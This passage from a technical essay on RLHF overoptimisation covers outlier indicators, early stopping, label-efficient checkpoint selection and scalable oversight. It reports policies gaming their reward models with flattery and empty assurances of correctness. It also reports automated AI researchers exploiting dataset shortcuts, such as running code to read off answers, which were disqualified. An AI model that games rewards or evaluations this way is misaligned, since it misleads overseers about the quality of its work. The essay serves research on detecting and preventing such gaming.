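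Suppose a policy gives 100 responses. Eighty form a cluster at a distance of 0.2 from the starting model's nearest response, and the other 20 form one at a distance of 5. The index is 80 × 0.2 + 20 × 5 = 116. If the distant cluster later grows to half the responses, the index rises to 260. The index's absolute size has no meaning because it depends on the number of responses and the scale of the vectors.

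A 2025 follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaces clusters with a statistical test called the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP). The test uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a new response's vector lies from the average of the starting model's vectors, relative to how much those vectors vary in that direction. For example, suppose the vectors have two independent components with standard deviations of 1 and 0.2. A response 1 unit from the average in only the first component is at a distance of 1, while a response 1 unit away in only the second is at a distance of 5.

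If the starting model's vectors follow a normal distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per component. With two components, 1% of the starting model's responses would have a squared distance above 9.2, which serves as the 1% cut-off for outliers. The response at a distance of 5 has a squared distance of 25 and counts as an outlier, while the response at a distance of 1 doesn't. MOP is the share of the policy's responses that are outliers. With a 1% cut-off, the starting model should score about 1%, which makes MOP easier to interpret than the earlier index.

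Either indicator can guide early stopping. *InfoRM* proposes stopping when the Cluster Separation Index jumps, because in its experiments the index rose abruptly as outliers appeared in runs against an ordinary reward model. A developer could also calculate MOP for every checkpoint and discard those with too many outliers before comparing the rest by learned reward. This would reduce the bias towards weak penalties and late checkpoints, because the highest-scoring policies often have the most unusual responses.

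The evidence that outliers are bad responses depends on GPT-4, which the researchers used to identify responses that exploited the reward model. They found that these responses appeared as outliers. A developer who trusts the outlier indicator can use it without GPT-4. But the test can only show that the indicator detects the kinds of exploitation GPT-4 recognises, and a developer with no trusted judge is most worried about the kinds GPT-4 would miss.

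The chi-squared test sets the cut-off for a single response, but not the share of outliers at which to stop training. That share is hard to choose because the distance measures how unusual a response is and doesn't distinguish a new skill from a new trick. If the starting model is poor, a much better policy should produce many responses unlike the starting model's, so a 5% limit might stop training before it has achieved much, while a 50% limit might allow serious exploitation. The normal distribution is also an approximation, so the 1% rate needs checking on fresh responses from the starting model.

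A developer who stops at a sudden jump doesn't have to choose an absolute level, but still has to decide how large a jump counts. Exploitation that spreads gradually may never cause a jump, and some exploitation may produce no outliers. For example, if the starting model already gives flattering answers 20% of the time, the vectors of a policy that always gives them may look normal because the starting model produced similar responses.

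A developer could set the threshold on an earlier model whose responses people can still judge, then keep it for the next model. Different reward models have different internal representations, so a threshold on the share of outliers would probably carry over better than one on raw distance. The threshold would still depend on trusted judgements, and on the assumption that the stronger model exploits its reward model in much the same way as the weaker one.

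## Tuning with a few trusted labels or on tasks with known answers

Many developers who can't have every checkpoint judged can still get a few hundred trusted judgements, perhaps from an expert with a week to spare or from an answer key to part of the task. How much these labels help depends on how the developer uses them.

### The cost of telling two runs apart

Suppose an expert compares responses from two runs to the same prompts. If the better run truly wins a share p of the comparisons, the number needed to detect its advantage is about

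n = 7.85 × 0.25 / (p − 0.5)².

The 0.25 is the variance of a single verdict when the runs are evenly matched. The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.842. The 1.96 limits the risk of declaring a difference between equal runs to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,906 |
| 55% | 785 |
| 60% | 196 |
| 70% | 49 |

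Ties raise the number of comparisons needed. If a third of the verdicts are ties and the developer discards them, detecting a 55% win rate takes nearly 1,200 comparisons. Testing all 250 checkpoints from the earlier example against the starting model would take about 196,000 comparisons, even without ties.

Choosing a run takes fewer labels than proving that it is better, because the developer can keep whichever run wins more often. With a true win rate of 55%, the developer picks the better run about 84% of the time with 100 comparisons and about 95% of the time with 270. If the runs are so close that the developer often picks the wrong one, the chosen run is only slightly worse. The full 785 comparisons matter more to a researcher who wants to claim that one method beats another.

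### Spending labels only on finalists

The developer can save labels by screening the runs with the learned reward and showing the expert only the highest-scoring ones. In the earlier example of 20 runs, where quality and error vary equally and independently, suppose a perfect evaluator picks the best of the five top-scoring runs. The chosen run's true quality averages about 1.8, compared with 1.32 for the top-scoring run and 1.87 for the best of all 20. The five include the best run about 80% of the time.

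Screening fails when higher scores go with lower quality. In the earlier example where the error varied twice as much as quality and had a correlation of −0.8 with it, the best run makes the shortlist only about 5% of the time, compared with 25% if five runs are picked at random. When the best run is left off the shortlist, experts judging the shortlist can't pick it.

*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) simulates a similar failure with an AI judge that overrates some options more than others. Choosing by the judge's scores alone never found the best option. Having people check every result found it, but at a high cost.

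A developer can reduce this danger by using the learned reward only to compare runs at equal KL divergence. The shortlist could then contain the highest-scoring run at each of five KL levels, including a low one, so that the expert decides how much drift to allow. A knockout between five finalists has four matches, so at 270 comparisons per match it would take 1,080 labels.

A few trusted labels can also test the judge before the developer relies on it. If a judge favors elaborate answers, its verdicts alone can't show whether a winning answer was better or only more elaborate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proposes using a small set of such labels to check for this bias. Among fifteen real AI judges, a bias towards long answers was strong in cheap models and absent in the most advanced ones, so a developer can't assume a given judge has or lacks it.

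### Correcting a judge with random audits

Trusted labels go further if they correct a cheap judge instead of replacing it. Suppose an AI judge compares two finalists on 10,000 prompts and gives the first a win rate of 62%. An expert then judges 500 of these prompts, chosen at random, and the first run's win rate on them is 5 points lower under the expert than under the judge. The corrected win rate is 57%:

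corrected average = judge's average on all prompts + average of (expert − judge) on the audited prompts.

This estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, because the random audit measures the bias. The judge's accuracy affects only how many expert labels are needed. If the expert and the judge disagree on 10% of prompts, the variance per label is about 0.10 instead of 0.25, and detecting a 55% win rate takes about 314 labels instead of 785. If they disagree on more than about a quarter of prompts, this simple correction needs more labels than using expert labels alone.

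*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests a more refined method of this kind. The method's conclusions remained valid when the judges were biased, when their errors were strongly correlated, and when they all failed together on about 8% of examples. The method also lets the developer check the result after each label and stop once the answer is clear, which would produce too many false positives with an ordinary significance test.

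The developer has to randomly choose which responses the expert audits, or correct for how they were chosen, because an expert who checks only the responses that look doubtful will see an unrepresentative sample of the judge's mistakes.

### Choosing which examples to label

If the developer only wants to know which run is best, some prompts are much more informative than others. Suppose two checkpoints give equivalent answers to 80% of prompts, and one wins 60% of the comparisons on the rest. Detecting the difference takes about 196 comparisons on prompts where the answers differ, and a random sample would need about 980 prompts to include that many. Active model selection uses the candidates' outputs to find the most informative examples.

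Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Validation Labels Do You Need?*, rank text classifiers in four steps:

1. A committee of the candidate models votes on the label of every validation example.
2. People label the examples on which the committee is least certain, and their labels replace its votes.
3. Models that do unusually badly on the updated labels leave the committee, and the process repeats.
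4. When the labelling budget runs out, the method ranks all the models by their accuracy on the mixture of human labels and votes.

On one news-classification task, 387 labels were enough to select a model, instead of the usual 2,000. The table shows how many points less accurate the chosen model was than the one selected using a fully labelled validation set.

| Dataset | No labels | 20% labelled at random | 20% labelled, least certain first | 50% labelled, least certain first |
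|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.98 | 1.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AG News | 5.38 | 5.31 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Yahoo Answers | 7.11 | 6.82 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Amazon reviews | 9.47 | 9.48 | 9.43 | 3.65 |
| Yelp reviews | 14.27 | 14.27 | 14.20 | 0.57 |

Choosing well made a large difference on the first three datasets, but on the last two it made almost none until people had labelled far more examples. The first column shows how much accuracy a developer can lose by relying only on the candidates' consensus.

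In *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) also start from the consensus, but they estimate how often each classifier confuses each pair of categories. They then label the example they expect to most reduce their uncertainty about which model is best. Across 26 tasks, the method found a model within one percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 labels more than half of the time, and with fewer than 100 labels more than 80% of the time.

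These two methods need a fixed list of categories. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to free text. Its method picks prompts where the models most likely to be best give dissimilar responses, and an expert then writes a reference answer. The method multiplies each model's probability of being best by e^(s/τ), where s is the similarity between its response and the reference, and τ controls how much one answer counts. With τ at 0.5, two equally likely models with similarities of 0.8 and 0.3 would move to 73% and 27%. On all 23 datasets, the method needed fewer labels than the best alternative, by up to 81.8%.

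Developers tuning RLHF would have to adapt these methods. Similarity to a reference answer is a poor measure of helpfulness or tone, so an expert would probably have to compare the responses directly. The candidates also come from the same starting model and often the same reward model, so they may agree because they share an error. Two checkpoints that both flatter the user will agree on the prompts where flattery does the most harm, and the method will not select those prompts for labeling. Reserving some labels for randomly chosen prompts would give the developer a chance to notice shared errors.

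### Revealing a few answers during training

The developer can also use trusted labels in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, from January 2026, tests this on grade-school mathematics problems. A model with 4 billion parameters served as both the policy and the judge. The reward was the log-probability of the judge answering "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct.

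Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching a policy trained with the answer key. When the researchers trained for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic and full of empty assurances that the answer had to be correct. Averaging the policy's verdicts with those of three other models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse.

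The researchers then included the correct answer in the judge's instructions for a small share of the training prompts. Accuracy remained stable when they did this for 10% of prompts and declined only slightly at 1%, which would be 100 answers in a training set of 10,000 prompts.

They suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's standard of correctness. Using log-probability as the reward may also help. If an empty assurance raises the judge's probability of "Yes" from 90% to 99%, the log-probability rises by only 0.095. If the judge is given the right answer and assigns a wrong solution a 0.01% chance of being correct, the log-probability is −9.2, which cancels almost a hundred of those gains. A reward limited to values between 0 and 1 would give rare labels much less influence.

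The result comes from one kind of problem, where a judge who knows the answer can quickly check a solution. On an open-ended question, an expert's answer would help the judge much less in deciding whether a different answer is also good.

### Training or selection

Labels can be more useful for training a model than for selecting a checkpoint, because the model can learn something from every label, while choosing among 250 checkpoints uses fewer than eight bits of information in total. Zhu and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning on clean validation labels usually worked better than using them to choose settings.

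Selection has the important advantage of keeping the labels independent of the policy. Once a policy has trained on a set of answers, its success on them no longer shows how well it does elsewhere. In the mathematics experiment, stopping early based on validation accuracy could also have avoided the collapse, though the policy could still have exploited errors in its judge if training had continued. The researchers didn't compare using labels for selection and for training with equal numbers of labels.

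The best way to split labels between training and evaluation probably depends on the kind of failure. A set of 100 labelled problems is enough to clearly detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 70%, but not from 90% to 88%. A developer could reserve about a hundred labels to catch a collapse and put the rest into training, where they may prevent one. If the policy trains on human preferences instead, adding a few hundred expert comparisons might change little, so using them to choose between finalists seems more sensible.

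### Labels that only rule answers out

Some questions are too broad for any one expert to answer. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still know that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate accuracy on multiple-choice questions from judgements that only rule out an answer.

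For each question, the developer picks one of the K options at random and asks the relevant specialist whether it is correct. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, and a "no" rules out that option. A model that answers correctly never chooses the ruled-out option. A model that answers incorrectly chooses it with probability 1/(K − 1), because each wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out. If q is the share of questions on which the model avoids the ruled-out option, then

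accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 70%.

Labels that only rule out an option carry less information than ordinary labels, which give the correct answer. Matching the precision of ordinary labels takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy. That is about 3.9 times as many with four options and 70% accuracy, and 71 times with 16 options and 20% accuracy. On a small set of Japanese company reports in 16 industries, a model's estimated accuracy was 10.8% using only ruled-out options, with a standard error of about 16 points, and 19.4% using ordinary labels, with a standard error of 7 points. Combining both kinds of label worked better than using either alone. On medical abstracts, it reduced the standard error from 0.96 points with ordinary labels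 to 0.73.

A developer who only wants to rank checkpoints can skip the formula, because a higher q always means a higher estimated accuracy on the same questions. Yin and colleagues also used the labels to guide an automated search for better ways of combining model calls, and the resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. But they ran the search with q and with the corrected accuracy and reported whichever did better, which favours their method.

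The experiments used ruled-out labels made from known answers, so they don't show how often real specialists make mistakes. The method also requires a list of options, which is available for some open-ended tasks, such as finding which component of a program caused a fault, but not for most requests for advice or creative writing.

### Stopping runs when an outside score falls

A developer who can evaluate a policy repeatedly during training has to decide when a lower score means the policy is getting worse. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies running many training jobs on shared hardware stop a run after two consecutive falls in an outside evaluation score and keep the best checkpoint.

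In the main experiment, the rule stopped 99.3% of the overoptimising runs and 1.5% of the healthy ones. Of the runs it stopped, 98.3% were overoptimising. A rule based on the training loss levelling off stopped 38.3% of the overoptimising runs and 24.7% of the healthy ones.

These results come from simulated training curves, and no policies were trained. The scores were generated from formulas in which 60% of RLHF runs peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then declined, while the rest kept improving apart from random noise. The rule suits curves of this shape, but real scores can fall and recover. Zhang and colleagues say the main thing missing is a test of the rule on records of real training.

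The simulation still shows how the rule depends on noise and timing. When noise in the evaluation score had a standard deviation of 0.01, every run the rule stopped was overoptimising. That share fell to 91% at 0.05 and 81% at 0.12. When the rule required four consecutive falls, it almost never stopped a run, because evaluations came only after every 15% of training and few runs had enough evaluations left after the peak.

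The noise determines how many labels the rule needs. An accuracy measured on 100 questions has a standard error of up to 0.05. With an answer key, the developer can reuse the same questions at every evaluation. If people have to judge new responses each time, 25 runs with six evaluations of 100 responses each would take 15,000 judgements. The rule is therefore practical when outside evaluation takes little human effort, and it saves computation more than labels.

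### Choosing settings on a similar task

If the target task has no trusted labels, the developer can choose settings on a similar task that has known answers. For example, someone training a policy to help with unsolved research questions could first tune it on a well-understood field. The rules of sandwiching allow this, as long as the experts on the target task aren't involved until the final grading.

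Settings chosen on tasks with known answers should carry over to other tasks more safely than a policy trained on them, because a search over a few learning rates and KL limits has little room to fit the peculiarities of one task. A policy trained on many tasks with answer keys could learn what the graders will accept, including their predictable mistakes, and would then appear to generalise well to any task graded the same way.

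The developer also has to decide which quantity to transfer. β and the number of training steps are unlikely to carry over well, because β depends on the reward scale and the number of steps can depend on the policy's size. A KL limit is more promising, provided that the reward models are similar in size and were trained on similar amounts of data.

Gao and colleagues' formula suggests how inaccurate a transferred limit could be and still be useful. Suppose the first task has coefficients of 1 and 0.5, so that gold reward peaks at 7.4 nats. If the second coefficient is really 0.4 on the target task, stopping at 7.4 nats still achieves 91% of the best possible gold reward, and if it is 0.6, 93%. The limit therefore doesn't have to be exact, but a target task whose reward model is much easier to exploit would need a much lower one.

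A developer who has several tasks with known answers can test in advance how well settings chosen on some tasks transfer to another. With five tasks, the developer would choose settings on four, measure how much worse they do on the fifth than that task's own best settings, and repeat this for each task. The test assumes that the target task resembles the ones tested. It would also fail if a policy could recognise tasks with known answers and deliberately behave better on them.

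### How well methods carried over in Anthropic's study

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) shows that success on one dataset can be a poor predictor of success on another. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. They could submit each idea to a server that used correct answers to calculate the share of the performance gap recovered. Their best result on a chat dataset was 0.97 after 800 combined hours, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers after seven days.

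The study then applied the two best methods to new tasks.

| Method | Chat | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second best | not given | 0.75 | Worse than no improvement |

The best method's result on coding was still about twice the human baseline. But the method brought no statistically significant improvement when the researchers applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. Anthropic cautions that this was an early trial of a single idea with a simple scoring method, but also says the automated researchers tend to exploit features of the particular models and datasets they work with.

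Some of the shortcuts would have been useless elsewhere. On mathematics problems, one copy noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the weak teacher. Another ran the code it was supposed to assess and read off the answer. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

The automated researchers could invent whole methods, so they had far more freedom to fit one dataset than a developer choosing among 25 combinations of settings. Ordinary tuning would therefore probably produce a smaller drop in performance on coding. But a developer should still test a choice on more than one additional task, because the second-best method failed even though it would have looked safe if tested only on mathematics.

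### When the test task is too easy

Tasks with known answers may differ from the target task in ways that make tuning look more successful than it is. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) study methods for getting a model to report what is true without human labels for the task. Some use no labels, and others train on a much easier task in the hope that the result generalises. The researchers identify three properties of the usual test datasets that real tasks often lack.

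- Truth is the most noticeable difference between the answers. When the researchers added a character who agreed with one of two mathematical solutions, chosen at random, performance fell. On political statements, most methods detected the speaker's leaning instead of factual accuracy, even though the prompt asked for accuracy.
- The examples are evenly split between correct and incorrect. In a task such as spotting malicious computer commands, almost all the available examples may be harmless. Performance there was poor even with balanced data, and it often got worse without it.
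- Every question has an answer. When the researchers mixed mathematics problems with statements of political values, the methods were often at least as confident about the political statements.

No method did well reliably on any of the three. Combining several predictors, or combining unlabelled data with the easy task, helped only sometimes.

The researchers also reused a setting from one version of a task on another. Several of the methods read a model's internal activations, and the researchers chose which layer to read by checking what worked best on the unmodified mathematics problems. They then used that layer on the modified versions, where the methods did worse. A developer who tuned on the easy version would have had no warning of this drop, though the experiments don't show how much of it came from the choice of layer.

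In RLHF, the corresponding risk is that the tuning task gives the policy few chances to exploit its reward model. A weak KL penalty may work on arithmetic because polished wrong answers are still easy to detect. On questions about personal decisions, the same penalty could let the policy learn to flatter. The tuning task should include convincing wrong answers, a realistic mixture of good and bad responses, and some questions that nobody can settle.

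An accompanying post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), warns that a method's weakness can go unnoticed until the method fails catastrophically, because the real task has no labels that would reveal the weakness sooner.
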